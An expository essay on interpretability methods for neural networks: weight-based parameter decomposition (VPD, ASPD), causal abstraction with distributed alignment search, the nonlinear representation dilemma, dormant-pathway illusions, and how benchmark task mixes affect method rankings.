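$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.62 & 0.78 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of *W* can be a part. On Monday, the activation vector is (0.62, 0.78), and the three parts give the values 1, 0.62 and 0.78. If they were treated as features, they would add up to twice the activation vector, as in Bushnaq's example. But the parts only have to add up to *W*, and they do. Two circuits can therefore read the same layer in different bases without double counting.

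This also makes it easier to test a circuit by itself, because removing the Monday part from the weights leaves the counting circuit's input unchanged, whereas removing a Monday feature from the activations changes it.

A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so the training objective has to select a meaningful one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applies it to a complete but small language model. Earlier versions had worked mainly on toy models.

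### The four training aims

The parts should add up to the original weights. VPD keeps track of whatever they leave out,

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

and penalises its size. The network should also not need Δ on any input.

The network should need few of the parts on any one input. A separate neural network estimates each part's causal importance *g* at each token, where 1 means removing the part would change the output and 0 means it would not. The training objective sums $g^p$ over all the parts. During training, *p* falls from 2 to 0.4, so the sum becomes more like a count of the parts in use.

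The output should survive the removal of unneeded parts. VPD multiplies each part by a number $m_c$, called a mask:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A part with an importance of 1 must have a mask of 1. A part with an importance of 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1, so VPD may remove it completely, partly or not at all. The model's predictions should stay almost the same for every choice of the $r_c$.

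Finally, each part should be simple. A rank-one part is already simpler than a full matrix, but it can still do two unrelated jobs. In some earlier decompositions, parts seemed to do one thing when their reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. VPD discourages this with an extra penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens *n* on which the network needs the part, roughly as *n* log₂(1 + *n*). In a batch of 1,000 tokens, a part needed on 500 has a penalty of about 4,480, while two parts each needed on a different 250 have a combined penalty of about 3,990. Splitting a part therefore lowers the penalty when the network rarely needs both of its jobs on the same token.

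Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that these are the best penalties, but found that they work well enough.

### Why an adversary chooses the ablations

Removing all the unneeded parts together and checking that the output stays the same is not a sufficient test. Bushnaq and colleagues give a counterexample with one made-up part for each text in the training data. That part produces the right output on its text and is marked as the only one needed there. The reconstruction is perfect, but the parts are only a lookup table, which one could build without looking inside the model. The table fails if some of the other parts stay switched on, because they interfere.

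The same condition prevents VPD from splitting the weekday circle without a reason. Suppose a matrix only copies the plane of the circle to the next layer. One could split the matrix into seven parts, each reading and writing along one day's direction, and mark only the current day's part as needed. With only the Monday part on, Monday comes out correctly, but with all seven on, the output is 3.5 times as long as it should be. Scaling every part by 2/7 corrects the combined output, but the Monday part alone then produces 2/7 of the right output. Two parts at right angles don't have this problem.

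An SAE's penalty favours seven features, one for each day, over two that span the plane. VPD would assign a separate part to Monday if the network used Monday separately. If a neuron reads the Monday direction and stays below its threshold on all other days, removing its part on those days changes nothing. In principle, then, VPD can distinguish a circuit that looks up days from one that uses the whole plane. It can't determine which two perpendicular directions are the right ones for copying a plane, because any pair works equally well, so its parts may need grouping into larger components.

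Testing random combinations of ablations would take less computation, but it misses the most damaging ones. Suppose 10,000 unneeded parts each change a logit by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. Switching each part on or off at random typically changes the logit by about 0.5, while keeping only the upward ones changes it by 50. VPD therefore uses random masks and also searches for the most damaging masks by gradient ascent. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without this adversarial search, the search could later find masks that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

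An unlimited adversary would be too strict a test, because it would rule out decompositions that seem reasonable. In a model with superposition, circuits that are not in use still add a little noise, and the adversary could select only the noise that happens to point in the same direction on a particular input. In evaluation, the adversary therefore has to use the same masks on a whole batch of texts, and in training it carries its masks over from one batch to the next. It is still an open question how strong the adversary should be.

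### Results on a small language model

The model has 67 million parameters and four layers. VPD split 24 of its weight matrices into 38,912 parts, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 of the parts ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token.

The original model's loss is 2.71. With all the parts switched on but without Δ, it is 2.72, and with random masks it is 2.84. Keeping only the parts whose importance is above zero raises it to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Although low, this percentage is higher than the 10 per cent reported for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features, even though VPD replaces almost the whole model. Few other methods report the figure.

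Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders for the same model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. For any given number of active units, VPD raised the loss less. The comparison favoured VPD, as they acknowledge, because VPD trains on the model's final output while transcoders normally train to match each layer. When they trained the transcoders on the final output as well, this advantage disappeared, but another one became visible. A transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders:

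| Method | Increase in loss, tested as trained | Increase in loss, tested the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one set of inputs instead of copying what each layer does. This is the study's best evidence that VPD's parts are closer to the model's own computation, though they are not the most accurate replacement in every setting.

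Another advantage of VPD is that it doesn't use more parts when more are available. When the number of available parts was varied from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. When units were matched between sizes, 57 per cent of the features in a transcoder with about 4,000 had more than one match in a transcoder with 32,000, compared with 2.7 per cent for VPD. The matching result is less convincing, because VPD's parts often have no close match at all in another run.

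In VPD runs that differed only in the random seed, the average similarity between a part's direction and the closest one in another run was 0.52 for reading directions and 0.48 for writing directions. Untrained decompositions score 0.13, so the agreement is not accidental. Transcoders trained in the usual way score 0.81, though those trained on the final output score slightly lower than VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and they care more about whether a decomposition is faithful than whether it is unique. That may be reasonable, but then it is harder to claim that any particular direction is the one the model reads.

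The decomposition is also not very robust. The average divergence from the original predictions rose from 0.83 when the adversary took 20 steps to find its masks to 25 at 160 steps and 40 at 320. Some supposedly unneeded parts therefore greatly affect the predictions in combination.

### How the model continues "The princess lost"

After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To see how it does this, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that keeps this prediction under adversarial ablation, and found a set of 150.

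The strongest path starts at "princess". Two parts in the first MLP layer respond to the word, and the second writes along a direction associated with women. In the last attention layer, one part reads this information at "princess" and another writes it at "lost", where it makes "her" more likely. Removing the last part of this path from the original model changes the top prediction to "his". The model attends to the previous word in this way in almost any text. The other main path starts at "lost", where parts of the third MLP layer detect a verb that a pronoun might follow.

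Without the adversary, the search found only six parts, nearly all of them on these two paths. They predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than the original model's, and they even work for "The lady lost". But with adversarial masks the probability falls below 0.0005, while the set of 150 parts keeps it at 0.443. The six parts are enough to produce the word, but the other parts help suppress alternatives.

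Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by switching off everything else. The neuron circuits for verb agreement may be an example, because the tests set all the other neurons to their averages at once. The reverse test helps somewhat, since it would reveal a second circuit that could perform the task alone, but it doesn't test other combinations.

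They also tested a part by changing the direction it writes along. The part is active at the start of emoticons, such as on the colon that begins a smiley. They made it write along the direction for the letter "o" so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. This worked without changing other text much, although a small add-on to the weights, trained on 947 examples, did better. They admit that they picked a task that suited the method.

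### Fewer assumptions and shorter descriptions

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition assumes less than other methods about the form of a network's representations. A transcoder replaces a layer with a much wider one, which can carry out computations that the original layer could not. Its designer has to guess the form of the computation, and a wrong guess can lead to problems such as feature splitting. In VPD, every combination of parts is a possible setting of the original network's weights, so the parts are different coordinates for those weights. VPD doesn't require activations to be sums of features, and a variable can be a direction, a plane or a curve.

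VPD still assumes that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a network that used all its mechanisms equally on every input could not be split up. VPD also splits the network into parts of rank one, so a mechanism that needs a two-dimensional plane appears as at least two parts.

Both kinds of method look for short descriptions. Dictionary methods describe an activation vector by listing the active features and their values, while VPD describes the weights in use on a given input by listing the parts that the network needs. Naming 205 parts out of 10,000 takes roughly 2,700 bits per token, and a reader who doesn't already know the parts also needs their contents.

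Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, and they say that VPD's objective is only a stand-in for this goal. Two parts can each be simple but interact in a complicated way when they feed the same neurons. The graph for "The princess lost" shows how strongly one part affects another on that prompt, but not what function connects them, so one couldn't calculate the output from the graph without the model. Bushnaq and colleagues know of no general measure of how simple a part's computation is. Bushnaq's argument against a shared basis was that it makes the graph of the computation complicated. VPD does not directly minimise the complexity of that graph, so the argument remains partly unsettled.

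### Tying weight parts to activation features

In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai introduce a method that restores some of the dictionary VPD had dropped. They argue that the weights alone don't determine which decomposition is right, and that the activations can supply the missing constraint.

Ideally, each part would affect or depend on only a few activation features. Checking this directly would require an experiment for every pair of a part and a feature, or about 1.4 billion pairs for a matrix with 36,864 of each. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), instead pairs each part with one feature from the start. When feature *c* is active, part *c* is switched on, and the output of the matrix is approximately

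$$\hat{y} = \sum_{c\ \text{active}} (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

where *x* is the matrix's input. During training, the features have to rebuild the activation vector, as in an SAE, and the active parts have to reproduce the matrix's output. VPD judges its parts by the model's final output, which becomes a less useful signal when many layers lie in between.

Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models, GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, with 32 active parts on average. They measured interpretability by asking a language model to find the odd one out among five examples, where guessing scores 0.20. On Gemma, ASPD scored 0.62 and VPD scored 0.20. ASPD's parts also overlapped much less in the tokens on which they were active (0.03 against 0.44). These results suggest that VPD does not yet work well on larger models, although the test covered only single matrices, and VPD's designers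 would probably have tuned it differently. Also training VPD to reproduce the matrix's output improved its results, but they remained worse than ASPD's.

They also connected parts in different layers. If one part writes along *u* and a later part reads along *v*, the strength of the connection depends on how often both are active and on the dot product of *u* and *v*, so they didn't need a list of features in between. This way, they recovered much of a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For example, parts that detect the repeated name feed a later part that steers attention away from it.

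But ASPD also gives up some of VPD's advantages. Cao and colleagues found that VPD's requirements to add up to the weights and survive arbitrary ablations had mixed or negative effects, so they dropped both. The ablation requirement stops VPD from splitting a mechanism into one part per item. ASPD's features also have to add up to the activation vector again. A part can read along a different direction from its feature's, but the dictionary still determines when the part is active. If the dictionary had features for animals but none for attributes, a circuit that reads size would have to be split into a separate part for each animal.

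### Two circuits in one subspace

None of these four studies shows that two circuits in a real model read the same subspace in different bases, although VPD makes it possible to describe such a case.

VPD's analysis of how its model closes brackets comes closest. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. At the position of "<", the circuit needs eight parts of one matrix in the second attention layer. Some respond to angle brackets, one to opening brackets of many kinds, and others to punctuation in general. The matrix therefore reads the same activation vector for both a specific symbol and the categories it belongs to, much as Bushnaq's imaginary model reads both animals and attributes.

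This does not establish that the bases differ. If "angled bracket", "opening bracket" and "punctuation" each had a separate direction, one dictionary could contain all three without counting anything twice. Ruling this out would require showing that the reading directions for the symbols and those for the categories lie in the same small subspace, and that each set spans it. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report this. All of these parts also belong to one circuit, while the original argument was about circuits that do different jobs.

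They compared what different attention heads read. In the second layer, several heads attend to recent tokens, and the subspaces they read overlap about as much as random subspaces would, or slightly less. This shows that the heads mostly collect different information. It provides little evidence about whether two circuits read the same subspace in different bases, because both circuits would have to read that subspace in the first place.

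Existing tools allow a direct test. One could take two circuits that use the same variable, such as the day of the week, and compare the reading directions of their parts. Removing each circuit's parts from the weights would then show whether the other circuit still works. But the reading directions are not yet reliable enough for this test. The average similarity between one run of VPD and the next is only 0.52, so a difference between the two circuits' directions could easily come from the method rather than the model.

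## How much freedom to choose a basis is too much

If two runs of the same method can give different reading directions, researchers who pick a new basis for every circuit, or for every step of a circuit, may be describing structure that the network doesn't have. With enough freedom to choose the basis, they could find almost any algorithm in almost any network. Most work on this problem uses causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

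### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to a part of the network's state, and changing a variable affects the output in the same way as changing the corresponding part. The function that says which part stands for which variable is the alignment map. In distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, this map is a rotation of the activation space. A researcher using DAS works as follows:

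1. Propose an algorithm with at least one intermediate variable.
2. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions the variable takes up there.
3. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. Rotate both activation vectors, copy the variable's coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and train the rotation until the network's output matches the algorithm's.
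5. On new pairs of inputs, measure how often the two outputs agree. This share is the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA).

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method so that training also sets the number of dimensions.

For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first computes *s* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. One layer has two neurons, with activation vector (0.6*s* − 0.8*c*, 0.8*s* + 0.6*c*) and output weights (−0.2, 1.4). The base input 1 + 2 + 4 gives the activation vector (−1.4, 4.8) and the output 7. The source input 5 + 1 + 2 gives the activation vector (2, 6). If we copy *s* = 6 from the source into the base, the algorithm gives 6 + 4 = 10.

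In the network, *s* lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and its value is 3 for the base and 6 for the source. Moving the base by 3 in this direction gives (0.4, 7.2), and the output becomes 10, as predicted. Copying only the first neuron from the source gives (2, 4.8) and an output of 6.32, so the test fails without the rotation.

The test can also reject a wrong algorithm. Suppose the proposed algorithm first computes *b* + *c*. The base inputs 1 + 2 + 4 and 2 + 1 + 4 produce the same activation vector in this layer, but the algorithm requires different outputs for them after the swap. No alignment map could produce both outputs from the same vector. This works only because the layer has lost the information that distinguishes *a* from *b*, and layers of a language model may lose very little information.

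### When the map does the computation

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be a rotation. Suppose a layer only copies two bits, *p* and *q*, and a later layer computes their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. An alignment map could turn (*p*, *q*) into (*p* XOR *q*, *q*), which is reversible. It turns the base (1, 0) into (1, 0) and the source (1, 1) into (0, 1). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (0, 0), which the inverse map turns back into *p* = 0 and *q* = 0, and the later layer outputs 0, as predicted. The prediction holds for every pair of base and source, so the claim that the copying layer already holds the XOR gets a perfect score, even though the map computed it.

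Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a map of this kind exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
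- The network performs the task correctly.

The second condition is less demanding than it looks. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, if rounding is ignored, transformers with random weights almost surely meet it.

The map in the proof works like a lookup table. Swapping coordinates creates combinations that no input produces, and the map can send each of these to an activation vector that leads to the required output. There are always enough vectors to do this, because the combinations are countable and uncountably many activation vectors lead to each output. Sutter and colleagues accept that this is extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't show that training could find such a map.

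They therefore trained nonlinear maps, using reversible neural networks, on several tasks. In one, a small network receives four vectors and must determine whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. With rotations, the IIA for an algorithm that computes both equalities fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the two variables are no longer there, but with nonlinear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent even in a network with random weights.

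The language model results are more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end in "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second sentence starts with the first or the second name. Only the two larger models learn the task, but nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent in all four before any training, when their weights were random. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained networks, because they can't do the task. The map can still succeed because a swap between two inputs creates a new activation vector, which the map can send to a point where the random network happens to give the right answer.

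The clearest evidence comes from networks whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", where each letter stands for whether two vectors are equal. They trained one to compute the two brackets separately, and the other to compute "A or C" and combine it with B. In the second layer, where this training had placed the algorithm's variables, the algorithm the network used got a perfect score with rotations, while the other got about 75 or 65 per cent, depending on the network. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms got almost the same score, so the scores could no longer identify the right one.

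The nonlinear representation dilemma is that researchers may miss variables a network stores nonlinearly if they allow only linear maps, but if they allow any map, a high score is no longer evidence that the network stores those variables.

### Many explanations of one small network

A network can have many explanations even without any rotation of its basis. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough for an exhaustive search.

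They first listed every circuit that still computes XOR when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. They then read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. On average, a circuit had 536 consistent readings. They also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithms to neurons. There are 56 ways to build XOR from simpler gates within the network's depth, such as "(*p* or *q*) and not (*p* and *q*)". They tested only two of these algorithms and found 159 ways to assign neurons to variables with an IIA of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm.

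As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the sparsest circuit still did not single out one explanation.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for larger tasks. XOR has only four inputs (apart from the noise used in training), so a neuron can match several gates by coincidence. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though adding gates beyond four did not reduce it significantly further. They also count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, but a network may store a variable twice. Finally, they test a circuit by removing everything outside it, which is the kind of test that made six parts look sufficient for "The princess lost".

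They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. But those layers are as narrow as the XOR network's, so this is weak evidence about language models.

### Dormant pathways

Even a single direction, with no nonlinear map, can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units. The hidden vector is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 on real inputs but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries the input to the output.

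We can now run the network on input 1 but replace the hidden vector's component along (0.71, 0.71, 0), the direction halfway between the first two units, with the component from input 5. The hidden vectors (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1) differ by 2.83 along this direction, so the swap turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction carried the signal. But copying the full values of the first two units from input 5 gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Swapping along the direction works only because it turns variation in the first unit into a change in the second.

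Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small's name-completing circuit, which Cao and colleagues partly recovered. They applied DAS at two places between the attention heads that signal the repeated name and the later heads that copy the other name: the residual stream and an MLP layer that seemed to contribute little. The table shows how much of the right name's lead over the wrong one each swap removed, and how often it changed the answer. A value above 100 per cent means that the wrong name was ahead on average after the swap.

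| What they swapped | Lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that later weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that later weights read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly helped the right answer, but swapping one direction within it removed almost half of that answer's lead. Most of this effect disappeared when the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero was removed, as expected if the direction acts through a dormant pathway. MLP layers can contain many such directions, because at least 2,304 of this layer's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, so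 it is a much better candidate for what the model uses.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about the network's geometry. In the three-unit example, one can write the output as *x* − *x* + *x*. The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) contributes *x*, the direction (0.71, −0.71, 0) contributes −*x*, and the third unit contributes the last *x*. On this reading, the suspect direction carries the signal, but another direction cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept that the roles in the toy network are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges them. But they find it implausible that MLP layers throughout a real model contain pairs of directions that cancel perfectly.

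Wu and colleagues also interpret a success rate of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything. In their own work on another model, Alpaca, they report an IIA of about 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so three components with this much effect would together change the answer. Makelov and colleagues' interpretation seems better for explaining how GPT-2 normally does the task, because swapping the whole layer does not transfer the signal. But a direction that rarely changes the answer is not a strong example of how DAS misleads people in practice.

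### Rotations, curves and arbitrary functions

Some freedom is harmless because it doesn't change the result of a swap. If DAS assigns the day of the week to a plane, a swap has the same result whether we describe the plane with two coordinates or with seven day directions, as in the earlier weekday experiments. A high score therefore can't show which of these directions the circuits read. To find out, a researcher has to swap single directions. No single DAS rotation can give "bear" and "furry" their own coordinates, because a rotation puts different variables at right angles and these two are only 45° apart. Testing both therefore requires a separate map for each circuit, and this limit matters for Bushnaq's argument.

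A rotation can't compare values, multiply them together or look anything up, so it can't do the network's computation. Choosing one direction among thousands can still misidentify which part of the network carries a variable, as the dormant pathway shows.

Curves allow an intermediate amount of freedom. To change Haiku's internal representation of the character count, Gurnee and colleagues used the average activation vector for each count. These averages form a curve, which they took from the activations without adjusting it to produce the right output. If researchers could place each point wherever it gave the right output, the curve would become a lookup table. Researchers also need evidence for the order of the points. A curve through the days of the week that starts at Monday can visit the other six days in 720 orders. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle, only six of those orders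 allow one rotation to carry each day to the next.

If the map to a new basis can be any function, it can do the whole computation itself, as in the XOR example. The map has too much freedom when it can combine information that the network has not yet combined.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

The best argument for allowing only linear maps comes from networks whose algorithm is known, where rotations identified the right algorithm and nonlinear maps didn't. In Pythia-410M, the score for rotations also followed the model's accuracy during training, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear representations, but say they cannot formally justify the inference.

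The restriction is a drawback if a network stores several values at different lengths along one direction, as some small recurrent networks seem to do. It also doesn't fully prevent a later layer's computation from being attributed to an earlier one. If the later layer computes XOR as |*p* − *q*|, swapping the earlier layer's values along the direction of *p* − *q* always gives the predicted output, although the earlier layer holds only the difference. Similarly, in the original DAS experiments, a representation perfectly matched a variable for whether one word entails another, but turned out to be made of representations of the words themselves.

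### Untrained networks and new inputs

An easy control is to run the same search on a network with random weights. If the score is just as high there, it isn't evidence of anything the network learned. The nonlinear maps fail this control badly. Passing it is not enough, though, because a map could score low on a random network and still fit two incompatible algorithms to a trained one. The control can also be too strict, since untrained networks sometimes have real structure, like the hue rotations that Sun found in an untrained vision network.

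Testing on new inputs catches maps that have memorised their training examples. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained Pythia-410M. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the rotation reasonably well. This is the most encouraging result for nonlinear maps, because it distinguishes a model that can do the task from one that can't.

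How well this control works depends on how much the new inputs differ from the training inputs. In the equality task, every test input was a fresh random vector, and the nonlinear map still scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network. The map had apparently learned a rule that works on new vectors, so the test could not show that the map, rather than the network, was solving the task. For another algorithm, which only copies the first vector, the map scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. It could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, so a low score can simply mean that the map is too small.

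### Agreement with the weights

Another restraint is to require that the network's weights read the proposed direction. In GPT-2, this check distinguished the suspicious direction in the MLP layer from the one in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues also calculated a direction in the residual stream from the gradient of the later heads' attention, without training it to change the answer. Swapping along it removed 111.5 per cent of the lead. This is good evidence that the residual stream carries the signal, because the two methods could easily have disagreed.

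Wu and colleagues argue that the check can reject a correct direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the signal, but only the part (0, 0.4, 0.2) of its direction lies along the output weights. They calculate that swapping along this part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the effect of swapping along the full direction, which raises it to 5.

Their calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output becomes 5 again. But the suspect direction then passes too, because the network has only one output, so the part of any direction that the weights read is a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the suspect direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the correct one does. The toy network is therefore too small for either version of the check to work. GPT-2's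 MLP layer writes to 768 dimensions, so the check can distinguish more directions there, but a partial drop in the effect is still hard to interpret.

VPD uses the weights more fully, since its parts must add up to them. This prevents a map from adding its own computation, but different runs can still give different results.

### Charging for the complexity of the map

Researchers could also allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. The same issue arose with probes, because a powerful probe can learn a property that the network doesn't use. Researchers proposed subtracting what a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues think that debate was never resolved, and they know of no principled way to decide how heavily to penalise complexity in alignment maps.

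Comparisons may not require a penalty for complexity. In Pythia-410M, the eight-layer map had perfect alignment from the beginning of training, while maps with one or two layers reached it only later. The complexity needed for a good score therefore fell as the model learned the task. A researcher could report how the score changes with the map's complexity, instead of a single score, and compare the results with those for an untrained network or a rival algorithm.

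Penalizing complexity would not catch a dormant pathway, because a misleading direction takes exactly as many numbers to specify as a correct one in the same layer. It would also have trouble with the XOR circuits. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node.

### Whether explanations have to be unique

Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers could stop requiring an explanation to be unique. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the network, and several explanations can do this equally well. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics likewise describe the same motion with different quantities and predict the same results. Wu and colleagues defend DAS on similar grounds, since the directions it finds can still be used to predict and change a model's behaviour.

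This is reasonable for two coordinate systems on one plane, since no intervention on the whole plane depends on the choice. It is also enough for someone who only wants to steer a model and has checked that the intervention works. It is less convincing for rival algorithms, because two explanations that predict the same results for the interventions someone has tried may predict different results for others.

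If we delete the first unit of the three-unit network, for example, the network still copies its input correctly, and swapping along the third unit still changes the output from 1 to 5. But swapping along the diagonal direction now does nothing, because the variation it relied on is gone. Someone who believed the diagonal carried the signal would have predicted the wrong result, so the pragmatic standard can also reject a misleading explanation if the tests are varied enough.

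## Comparing methods when the best basis depends on the task

The choice of tasks also affects which method looks best. If different circuits use different bases, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing methods) favours whichever basis suits most of its tasks. A different set of tasks could then reverse the ranking, even if the network and methods stayed the same.

### How the mix of tasks decides the ranking

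The two codes for the days of the week show how this can happen. Suppose a benchmark has *n* circuits that each look up a fact about one day, and one circuit that adds a number of days to a day. We count one unit of cost for each weight in a lookup and for each pairing or product in the addition. A lookup then costs 1 in the item code and 2 on the circle, and the addition costs 49 in the item code and 4 on the circle. The totals are

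$$\text{item code: } n + 49 \qquad \text{circle code: } 2n + 4.$$

The circle is cheaper until *n* reaches 45, where the two are equal, and the item code is cheaper after that.

A third method could use the item code for the lookups and convert the day to the circle for the addition. The conversion matrix has two rows and seven columns, so it adds 14 to the total, which becomes *n* + 4 + 14 = *n* + 18. This is always less than the total for the item code alone, and it is less than the total for the circle alone once *n* exceeds 14.

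| Lookups | Item code | Circle code | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54 | 14 | 23 |
| 30 | 79 | 64 | 48 |
| 60 | 109 | 124 | 78 |

The circle is the best of the three with five lookups and the worst with sixty. The ranking also depends on counting the conversion. Without it, the total for switching would be *n* + 4, which would beat both fixed codes on any benchmark with at least one lookup, even if the network never switched.

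These results depend on the counting rule, which is only a convention. If we also count 1 for the threshold that each lookup on the circle needs, the item code has the lower total starting at 23 lookups instead of 46. If we count a pairing's three weights (two in and one out), that number rises to 143. If we count only what is active on a single input, as an SAE's sparsity penalty does, only one of the 49 pairings counts, so the item code's total is at most *n* + 1 and is always lower. If we count dimensions, the circle always has the lower total, with two against seven.

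### Methods that choose a new basis for every variable

Published benchmarks usually score how well a method's interventions work, not how long its description is. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether methods can find the part of an activation vector that holds only one attribute of a thing. Its data covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A typical test replaces the "continent" part of the vector for Paris with the same part of the vector for Tokyo. The model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same.

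They tested Llama 2 7B on entities and on prompts that the methods had not seen in training:

| Method | What determines its directions | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | Nothing, everything is swapped | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | Variance | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | Sparse reconstruction | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Mask | The raw coordinates | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | Labels | 56.5% | 57.3% |
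| Multi-task DAS | Labels for all attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Ordinary DAS trains a subspace only to change the intended attribute, while multi-task DAS also trains it to leave the others unchanged. Multi-task DAS still learns a separate subspace for each attribute, and these subspaces don't have to fit together in one basis. The SAE has to use one dictionary for all the attributes of a city, and labels only help to pick features from it. Huang and colleagues point out that the SAE is also at a disadvantage because it replaces the activation vector with an imperfect reconstruction, whereas a rotation can be reversed exactly.

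Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark that includes part of RAVEL, gave the fixed bases more help. For each variable in a proposed algorithm, they used labelled examples to train a mask that selects raw coordinates, principal components or SAE features. DAS used the same kind of labels to learn new directions. The table gives the interchange-intervention accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

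| Variable | DAS | Raw coordinates | PCA | SAE | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a list | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer to a science question | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

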